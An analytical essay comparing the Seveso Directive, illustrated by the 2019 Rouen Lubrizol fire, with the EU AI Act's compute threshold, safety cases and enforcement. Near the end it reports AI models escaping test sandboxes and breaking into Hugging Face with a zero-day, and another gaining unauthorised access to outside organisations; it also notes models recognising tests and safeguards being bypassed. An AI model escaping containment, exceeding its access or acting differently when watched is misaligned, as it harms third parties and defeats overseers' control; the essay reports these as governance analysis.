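Safety distances keep homes and shops away from a dangerous site, but its nearest neighbour is often another industrial site. On 26 September 2019, a fire in Rouen burned at both the Lubrizol chemical plant, an upper-tier establishment, and the adjoining warehouses, which the Directive did not cover. Inspectors had visited the plant more than thirty times since 2013, but had supervised the warehouses under lighter rules than their size required.

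### The fire at the plant and the warehouses

Lubrizol makes additives for engine oils and industrial lubricants about 3 km from the centre of Rouen. Its storage areas adjoined four warehouses run by NL Logistique, a subsidiary of the transport company Normandie Logistique. The waste-treatment firm Triadis was on the far side of the warehouses.

According to BARPI's *Incendie sur deux sites industriels aux zones d’entreposage mitoyennes* (2020), a Triadis employee saw the flames and called the fire brigade at 02:39. The fire began in an area covering part of Lubrizol's outdoor store and a corner of the warehouses, but investigators could not tell which site it started on. Lubrizol had no automatic fire detection in the outdoor store and relied on staff to spot fires during their rounds. Its first alarm sounded because the flames destroyed a manual alarm box. The warehouses had smoke detectors,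 but no sprinklers, no water reserve and nobody on site at night.

Many of the liquids were in 1,000-litre plastic containers, which melted and fed a burning pool. The drains soon overflowed, and the pool carried the fire to other storage areas. Sprinklers started automatically in Lubrizol's largest storage building, but they shared a reserve of about 2,000 cubic metres of water with a water curtain and the firefighters' mobile equipment. The reserve ran out after an hour and a half, the sprinklers stopped, and the building burned. A single failure could disable all these safeguards, as it could the valve and alarm that share a detector at the chlorine depot. Putting out the fire took more than 20,000 cubic metres of water.

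Nobody died or was seriously injured. The smoke plume was 22 km long, and over the next three weeks 254 people went to hospital emergency departments with complaints they linked to the fire. Nine of them stayed for a few days. Farmers lost 10 million litres of milk because of restrictions on dairy products, which lasted 19 days.

About 9,500 tonnes of goods burned:

| Goods | Quantity burned |
|---|---|
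| Lubrizol products at the plant | 5,250 t |
| Lubrizol products in the warehouses | 1,690 t |
| Other goods in the warehouses, mostly food-grade gum | 2,560 t |

Hardly any of this counted as flammable under the Directive. Most of the Lubrizol products had a flash point, the temperature at which a liquid's vapour can catch fire, above 93°C. Annex I's categories for flammable liquids generally stop at 60°C, and fewer than 10 tonnes of the products had a flash point below that. The plant was in the upper tier because its products are toxic to aquatic life, not because of the fire risk. According to BARPI, 584 tonnes of the products involved fell into a category with an upper-tier threshold of 200 tonnes. Some of the contaminated firefighting water did run into a dock on the Seine and kill fish.

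### What inspectors knew about the two sites

Chevet, Homobono and colleagues investigated the fire for two government inspectorates. In *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen* (2020), they found that Lubrizol had moved into the upper tier in 2009 without enlarging its capacity or changing its processes. They attribute the move to the summation rule, while BARPI writes that the plant exceeded several thresholds outright after France revised them.

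The inspections between 2013 and 2019 covered accident risks, emergency exercises and complaints about smells. But almost all experts had regarded a fire in liquids of this kind as a minor risk, and inspectors who shared this view could visit often without questioning the lack of fire detectors in the yard. Chevet and colleagues criticised hazard studies for concentrating on rapid, lethal accidents and neglecting slower but powerful ones, even where cheap measures would have helped. Inspectors at Toulouse had similarly concentrated on chlorine and ammonia.

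The failure at the warehouses was different, because the authorities were applying the wrong regime. Besides the Seveso rules, France has three general regimes for industrial sites: declaration (the lightest), registration and full authorisation. Because of their volume, the warehouses had come under the authorisation regime in 1992 and the registration regime in 2010. Each time, the company kept the rights of an existing site without telling the authorities about the site's new status, so they continued to require only a declaration. The site held about 8,000 tonnes of goods, half of them Lubrizol's, but the company did not have to produce a hazard study.

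On the night of the fire, the authorities did not know exactly what was burning. The Lubrizol products alone had more than 600 references. Before they had a full list, the authorities closed schools and advised people in 13 municipalities to take shelter, and experts estimated the contents of the smoke from the products' safety data sheets. An inquiry by the French Senate found that officials had struggled to learn in real time what an upper-tier site held and where. Sometimes the operators did not know exactly either.

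This qualifies the argument that quantities are easy to check. An operator can find its tier from the largest amount it may hold in each category, which an inspector can take from a permit or the capacity of the tanks. But firefighters need to know what is in each building when a fire starts, so a site can be in the right tier and still have a stock list that is useless to them.

### Neighbouring sites under Article 9

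Article 9 of the Directive deals with domino effects between neighbouring establishments. Once the competent authority identifies a group at risk, the operators must exchange information and take the combined danger into account in their prevention policies, safety reports and emergency plans. They must also work together to inform the public and neighbouring sites that the Directive does not cover.

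The warehouses were not an establishment under the Directive, so Article 9 could not require NL Logistique to tell Lubrizol about the warehouses' missing sprinklers. An operator's notification must include details, "where available", of nearby sites that could cause or worsen an accident, including sites outside the Directive. The authority must pass on any further information the operator needs for Article 9, but in Rouen it had recorded the warehouses under the wrong regime.

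Lubrizol was better placed than most operators to know about its neighbour, since it was a major customer and had recently discussed buying some or all of the warehouses. Chevet and colleagues nevertheless found that Lubrizol's hazard study took too little or no account of domino effects. If Lubrizol had bought and run the warehouses, they would have become part of its establishment and its safety report would have had to cover them, even though the sale itself would not have changed the danger to the neighbourhood.

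### The inquiries, the new rules and the court case

In its June 2020 report, the Senate inquiry denounced "unacceptable blind spots" in the prevention of industrial risks, according to L'Express' *Lubrizol : un rapport du Sénat dénonce les "manquements" de l'État* (2020). Paris-Normandie's *Lubrizol : le sénat tonne contre la «cacophonie gouvernementale»* (2020) reports that the senators suspected inspectors of leniency towards the operator. The National Assembly held a separate inquiry, whose remit included the rules for Seveso sites and the industrial sites next to them.

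Chevet and colleagues proposed that the law treat combustible liquids like flammable ones wherever a fire could plausibly start, and set special rules for plastic containers. Under their proposals, old sites with inherited rights would have to commission an expert review showing that they could continue without significant risk. The operator of a site hit by an accident would have to give the authorities a list of its actual stocks in real time.

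The government adopted several of these ideas. In September 2020 it tightened the rules for stores of combustible liquids and required Seveso operators to keep an up-to-date stock list that the authorities can consult during an accident. That December it created a bureau to investigate industrial accidents, as Chevet and colleagues had also recommended. In January 2022 the Sénat called the changes to industrial safety significant but still had its own proposals for new legislation.

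The criminal case has moved more slowly. On 27 February 2020, the Paris judicial authorities placed Lubrizol under formal investigation on two counts, one of them polluting water, according to *L’entreprise Lubrizol mise en examen pour déversement de substances nuisibles* (2020), a note by the campaign group Notre Affaire à Tous. The other count concerned safety standards, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Lubrizol vows to fight charges*. The company also faced an order to pay more than €4 million, and promised to defend itself vigorously. A formal investigation is not a finding of guilt. The Senate noted in January 2022 that the inquiry was still open, and no verdict appears to have followed.

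The Paris prosecutor ruled that everything seized for the criminal inquiry was confidential, so Chevet and colleagues could not see it during their technical investigation.

### Inspections and prohibitions

Article 20 requires a system of inspections that does not depend on receiving a safety report. Inspectors must examine the technical, organisational and managerial systems in use at the site, and check that any report "adequately reflects the conditions" there. At Buncefield, inspectors therefore did not have to wait for the unfinished assessment of the safety report before testing the switch.

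Authorities by default visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. An authority can set a different interval if it has systematically appraised the hazards. The appraisal must consider at least the possible harm to people and the environment and the operator's record of compliance. Safeguards can therefore have some effect on how often a site is inspected, because an operator that follows the rules may receive fewer visits while staying in the same tier.

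The authority must send the operator its conclusions and the actions it requires within four months after an inspection. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. It must also investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible.

The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) gives inspection figures for the two most recent reporting periods. The Commission's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a study by consultants, allows a comparison with the last years of Seveso II.

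| Period | Upper-tier sites inspected at least yearly | Lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 58% | 77% |
| 2015–2018 | 69% | 65% |
| 2019–2022 | 65% | 86% |

The lack of yearly visits to 35% of upper-tier sites in the latest period did not necessarily breach the law, because the Commission reports that the inspection programmes for these sites relied on a systematic appraisal. Several countries blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for less frequent visits. The share for lower-tier sites improved greatly, but it had fallen in the period before.

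These figures count visits but don't measure their quality. The accidents at Toulouse and Rouen show that frequent inspections can miss a hazard that nobody considers important.

Article 19 requires the authority to prohibit the use of a site, or the affected part of it, if the operator's measures are seriously deficient. In judging this, the authority must take into account any serious failure to carry out the actions that inspectors required. It may also close a site whose operator has missed the deadline for a notification or safety report. The operator can appeal.

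Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states used this power against 67 establishments, or 0.6% of the EU total. The other 18 reported no prohibitions. Either serious deficiencies are rare there or the authorities prefer milder measures, and the figures do not show which.

Lubrizol later faced one of these milder measures. Inspectors from DREAL Normandie, the regional environment authority, visited the Rouen plant on 13 March 2025 (*Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées*, 2025). Frangne (2025) reports in *Risque d'explosion ou d'incendie* that on 5 May the prefect formally ordered the company to correct several failings in areas with a risk of explosion. DREAL Normandie returned in October after giving six days' notice. An announced visit is enough to check fixed equipment, but it can miss bad habits, such as leaving a test lever in the wrong position, because staff can put things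 right beforehand.

### Accidents in each tier

Member states report major accidents to an EU database, along with near misses that others could learn from. For 2019 to 2022, the Commission counted 87 published events: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other event. Most happened at upper-tier sites.

The 62 major accidents average 15.5 a year. The Commission concluded that major accidents had fallen to 22 a year, from an earlier average of just under 30, but 22 is the yearly average for all 87 events.

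The true number is probably higher, because the database omits accidents that are still under investigation or whose reports countries have not finished. It shows 24 major accidents for 2021 and only 6 for 2022, probably largely because of late reporting. The Directive requires a first report within a year, but the Commission found that reporting takes six months to two years on average. Countries may also hold back their analysis of the causes if it could affect a court case.

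The older average included all 490 events that countries reported for 2000 to 2014, of which 101 were still unpublished when the consultants did their study. If the same share were missing from the recent figures, the real total for 2019 to 2022 would be about 110 events, or 27 a year, compared with 33 a year in the earlier period. That would still be an improvement, but a smaller one than the Commission's figures suggest.

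The Commission's figures for deaths and injuries also conflict. Its text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries for 2019 to 2022, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24 deaths and 96 injuries. The text also lists 33 accidents at chemical installations and 29 at refineries and petrochemical plants, but no industry in the accompanying chart has more than 18. The Commission does not explain these differences, so none of the totals is a reliable basis for judging a trend.

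New data may take time to appear. The European Environment Agency took over the database in January 2026 from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which had stopped accepting reports in late 2025. Each country must confirm that its old records transferred correctly before it can submit new ones.

The older figures are more useful for comparing the tiers. About 70% of the major accidents between 2000 and 2014 happened at upper-tier sites and 17% at lower-tier ones, and the tier of the remaining 13% is unknown. In 2014, 44% of establishments were upper-tier. On these numbers, an upper-tier site was about five times as likely as a lower-tier one to have a reported major accident. Even if every accident of unknown tier happened at a lower-tier site, an upper-tier site would still be about three times as likely to have one.

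This suggests that the tiers direct attention to the sites with more accidents. But part of the difference comes from the reporting rules. A country must report a fire, explosion or leak if it involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance, which for chlorine is 1.25 tonnes. Sites with large stocks reach that amount more easily, so the database would include more accidents there even if something went wrong equally often at every site. Large sites also tend to have more tanks, pipes and deliveries, so more can fail.

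Accident counts are an imperfect test of quantity thresholds, which are meant to reflect how bad an accident could be rather than how often one will happen. A better test would compare the harm per accident in each tier.

The Commission also said its data were evidence that the Directive contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but proving it would require a comparison with similar sites that the law does not cover. The 2017 study looked for a comparison abroad but could not determine whether the EU does better than other regions, because no country outside the EU reports accidents under an equivalent definition.

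### Accidents below the thresholds

The database is a poor guide to accidents at sites below the thresholds, because countries only have to report accidents at establishments the Directive covers. A few accidents outside the Directive's full scope drew attention because they were so serious, such as the Enschede fireworks explosion of 2000, which killed 22 people.

Rouen is a more instructive case because 4,250 tonnes, or 45% of what burned, were in the warehouses, which the Directive did not cover. Lower thresholds would not necessarily have brought them under it, because much of what they held was ordinary combustible material, such as gum and pallets, that Annex I does not list. National law covered the warehouses, and if the authorities had applied the right regime, they would have had more reason to ask about sprinklers. The fire is therefore a stronger argument for better national supervision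 of sites below the thresholds than for changing the thresholds.

*Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments* (2025), an article in *Chemical Engineering Transactions*, proposes a more formal solution, a legal category for sites outside both tiers that could still cause an event equivalent to a major accident. Their operators would need a prevention policy and a safety management system, and would have to inform local residents about the risks. Authorities would inspect the sites. These duties are close to those of the lower tier.

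Deciding which sites belong in the new category is the difficult part. Another quantity threshold would create a third tier, and sites just below it would still be left out. A criterion based on risk would again require the authority to have an analysis before it knew whether the law applied. A workable compromise might be to include any site that shares a boundary with an upper-tier establishment and stores more than a set amount of combustible goods. An inspector could check both conditions in an afternoon, and the warehouses in Rouen would probably have met them.

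### Reducing the hazard or avoiding the threshold

Operators can also get below a threshold deliberately, by cutting their stocks or dividing a site between companies. Published evidence on how often this happens is hard to find. The EU's central database could not settle the question, because the Directive requires countries to supply each establishment's name, address and activities but not the quantities it holds, and the database excludes sites below the lower threshold. Researchers would need stock figures from national permits to see whether an unusual number of sites hold just under a threshold quantity.

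Lubrizol's plant was already in the upper tier and stayed there, so storing products in the warehouses next door did not spare it any duties and was not avoidance. The effect was still similar, because thousands of tonnes of the company's goods were in buildings that needed no hazard study.

A smaller stock improves safety if less can escape in the worst accident, including from anything the operator has moved next door or onto the road. The chlorine depot, for example, starts with 20 tonnes of chlorine and an upper-tier health sum of 1.05, and its other two stocks do not change.

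| Change | Depot's upper-tier sum | Depot's tier | Chlorine left in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut chlorine to 18 t | 0.97 | Lower | 18 t |
| Cut chlorine to 8 t | 0.57 | Lower | 8 t |
| Transfer 12 t to a separate company next door | 0.57 | Lower | 20 t |
| Stop storing chlorine | 0.25 | Lower | None |

After any of the four changes, the depot no longer has to write a safety report. The first change ends most of the operator's upper-tier duties but removes only a tenth of the chlorine, while the second removes more than half.

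The third leaves the same amount of chlorine in the area. The new neighbour, with 12 tonnes, would also be a lower-tier establishment, so neither company would have to write a safety report for the 20 tonnes between them. Separate tanks might limit how much escapes in a single leak, but a fire could damage both. Article 9 would allow the authority to treat the two sites as a group and make them exchange information. If one operator still controls both sites, the authority could also challenge the division as existing only on paper.

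The best example of real hazard reduction at Rouen was the removal of two tanks of liquefied petroleum gas, which did not affect the plant's tier. Lubrizol agreed to remove them while the authorities were preparing the French risk prevention plan for the surrounding area, approved in 2014. The tanks had stood between the plant and the warehouses, close to where the fire broke out in 2019.

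## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

Like the Seveso Directive, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the heaviest duties to those above a fixed quantity. The quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The operator of a chemical site can leave the upper tier by reducing its stock, but an AI developer can only delete a model, not reduce the compute already used to train it.

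The Act's structure is otherwise similar to Seveso's. Compute determines which developers need the closest supervision, and regulators then examine those developers' safeguards. But unlike a chemical operator, an AI developer can contest its status.

### Counting the operations

The Act's top category is for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can competently perform many different tasks. A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and could spread widely through products built on the model.

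A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training on this scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing such models.

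Developers can estimate the compute of a typical language model by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An initial training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP reaches 90% of the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute. The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that this includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If these take another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

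The calculation resembles Seveso's summation rule, but it covers one model at a time. A company with five separate models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the threshold for all of them, whereas the chlorine depot has to add up the chlorine in all its tanks.

The Act also has something like a lower tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only an indication, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the market, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some open-source models are exempt from the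 documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

### Duties above the threshold

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The chlorine depot must also notify its authority before a large delivery arrives.

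The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Claims Journal (2025) also lists adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Commission wants providers to manage systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which it counts from the start of the main training run.

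The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs the Code writes a general framework for managing systemic risk and reviews it every 12 months. For each model, it identifies the risks, develops scenarios, runs evaluations at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with acceptance criteria it set in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

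The company records this work in a model report, the Code's nearest equivalent to a Seveso safety report. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers that have not signed the Code must tell the office how they intend to comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

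Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This standard is more specific than Seveso's "all necessary measures", but the state of the art in AI safety is much less settled than good practice for storing chlorine.

### What a provider can contest

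When a provider notifies the European Commission that its model exceeds the threshold, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission distinguishes two possible arguments in its guidelines.

One argument a provider can make against the presumption is that its model does not have high-impact capabilities. The provider can support this with actual or predicted benchmark scores and information about the model's design, size, training data and training methods. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

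The provider's second possible argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but still poses no systemic risk. The Commission considers that mitigations, whether already in place or planned, "are not suitable grounds for a model being excluded from classification". In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks that the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same safeguards towards that duty. The Commission does not explain what other evidence could make this argument succeed.

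Like the depot's scrubber, a filter that blocks dangerous requests therefore matters for the later assessment but does not change the category. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Capabilities and safeguards are not always easy to tell apart. A developer might remove texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. Kyrychenko and colleagues list filtering training data among the Code's safety mitigations, but the Commission also wants information about data selection when a provider disputes a model's capabilities. The developer could reasonably compare the filtering to diluting a chemical, which changes the hazard itself. The model would probably stay in the category anyway, because a model that knows nothing about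 pathogens can match the most advanced models in most other fields.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. This procedure is stricter than the site exemption that the Commission proposed for Seveso in 2010, which had no review date.

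The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the top category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that category. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it gives new reasons. Seveso gives inspectors no such power over a site that holds slightly less than a threshold quantity.

### Compute as a first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute as a basis for regulation mainly on practical grounds. Training any model requires compute, and developers can estimate the amount beforehand and express it as a single objective number that a regulator can verify afterwards. Training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. More compute also tends to produce more capable models, although particular abilities can appear suddenly. Smaller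 versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, did arithmetic poorly, but performance improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on training compute, capabilities and risk. It calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only as an initial filter. Capabilities are a better proxy and should help decide when a model needs more safeguards. Risk would be the ideal basis for that decision, but risk estimates are still too unreliable, and a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates. Estimates for a single chemical plant can differ tenfold, so unreliability is at least as serious a problem for AI, which is newer and has far less accident data.

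Training compute is a less direct measure of danger than tonnage. The chlorine in a tank could itself poison people, while the training operations are over by the time anyone uses the model. Their effect depends on the data and methods, and methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when lawmakers adopted the Act in June 2024 would take about a tenth as much by December 2026.

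Meanwhile, according to the same article, training compute for notable and frontier models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If this rate continued, the largest runs would have grown roughly 30 to 55-fold over the same two and a half years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, while efficient developers can match the capabilities of 2024 without crossing it.

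The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that progress increasingly comes from refining models after their main training run and from letting them use more computing power to work out an answer. The Act counts the computation used to refine a model but not the computation used to answer, so a model has the same training compute whether it has a second or an hour to answer.

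The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed compute threshold, and lets the boundary change with a model's tools and permissions. This definition is closer to the danger, but somebody has to test a model to know whether it is covered. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. If Seveso tiers were based on risk, somebody would similarly have to assess a chemical site before knowing its tier.

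The Act uses compute for the presumption and capabilities for the final classification. But it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise. A model could therefore drop out of the category because its competitors have improved, even if it is as dangerous as before. Seveso is more consistent on this point, because chlorine's classification does not depend on whether more toxic gases exist.

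### The two laws compared

| | Seveso Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law measures | Tonnes of dangerous substances present at an establishment | Total operations used to train a model |
| What the upper threshold triggers | Safety report, emergency plans and more public information | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Who can change the threshold | Parliament and the Council, through new legislation | The Commission, by delegated act |
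| Can a regulated party contest its status? | No, if the quantities and classifications are correct | Yes, by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk |
| Where safeguards count | Safety report, inspections and land-use planning | Risk assessment and mitigation, including the model report |

The similarity is structural. It does not mean that lawmakers copied one law from the other.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which makes sense because new algorithms can make the figure outdated within months. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵ FLOP and shows no change to the article from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Seveso's tonnages need revising less often because the properties of a chemical such as chlorine stay the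 same, and reclassification accounts for new knowledge about it.

The right to contest a classification also suits compute better than tonnage, because a large training run might produce a mediocre model, while 20 tonnes of chlorine always have the same hazardous properties. Under the Commission's guidelines on AI, providers can contest a classification with evidence about what a model can do, but not about how well they control it. This is much the same result that lawmakers reached when they rejected exemptions for well-contained chemical sites.

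AI models differ from dangerous substances after an accident or a theft. A chlorine leak reduces the amount left in the depot's tank, but someone who steals a model can copy it any number of times, and its owner still has the original. Withdrawing a model from the market does not remove the copies people made while the developer offered it for download. The Act also has no equivalent of a safety distance, because people can use a model from anywhere with an internet connection. The closest thing to one is an isolated test environment, which relies on software working properly rather than on empty land.

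### Safety cases from the chemical industry

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, link AI to chemical regulation more directly. They propose that AI developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They cite precedents from several industries, including onshore petrochemical sites under Britain's 2015 COMAH regulations, which implemented Seveso III. They do not mention the Directive itself.

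They write that regulators in these industries must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. Seveso is less strict, because the authority examines the safety report but does not have to issue a licence.

A safety case has four parts: its scope, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. In one example, the developer must show that the system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for further training with more than 10% of the original compute. Once the system exceeds these margins, the developer must write a new case.

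Buhl and colleagues describe several kinds of argument that a developer could make. An "inability" argument is that the system cannot cause serious harm. A "control" argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system could cause it. Chemical law draws almost the same distinction between hazard and safeguards. In these terms, the Commission accepts inability arguments when a provider contests its model's classification, while control arguments belong in the model report.

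The proposal relies heavily on inability arguments for present systems, and Buhl and colleagues expect these to stop working as capabilities grow. It would then have to rely more on control arguments, but in 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting them. Users could easily get around safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. A chemical engineer can test a valve thousands of times under known conditions, but an AI developer has to consider users who deliberately look for weaknesses, and perhaps a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

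Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to detailed rules for the most dangerous systems because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and only a few wealthy companies would have to comply. They accept the main criticisms, which are that a safety case can create false confidence, that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that a regulator needs enough experts to review them.

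Experience in the chemical industry supports that caution. At Buncefield, the safety report did not match the site, and the authority was still assessing it more than two years after it was due. An AI company could release several new models in that time. A sensible rule would require the safety case before release and let the regulator check a few critical claims in depth, much as a good inspector checks everything a safety report says about one chlorine hose.

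### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also require mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers.

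The AI Act's first major test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They used a zero-day flaw, one that the software's makers did not yet know about. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

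The AI Office asked the companies for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission asks these questions about safeguards after the threshold has identified which companies must answer.

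On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the two companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, adds that the decision might slip to January. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Whether the Act applies at all is in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers argue its research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If the models were not yet on the market when they escaped, the companies can argue that the duties did not yet apply.

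The Commission also has arguments for applying the Act before a model's launch. It counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run, includes development before the model reaches the market, and requires providers to manage systemic risk throughout. Providers may also have to notify it before training starts, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover the period before launch. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the companies were already selling the models, or earlier versions that the Commission regards as the same model.

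Seveso leaves less room for this dispute because it has no general exemption for research. Twenty tonnes of chlorine count towards the tier even if the operator keeps them only for experiments. Developers often test a model's most dangerous abilities before releasing it, so a broad reading of the AI Act's exemption would put some of the riskiest tests outside the Commission's authority.
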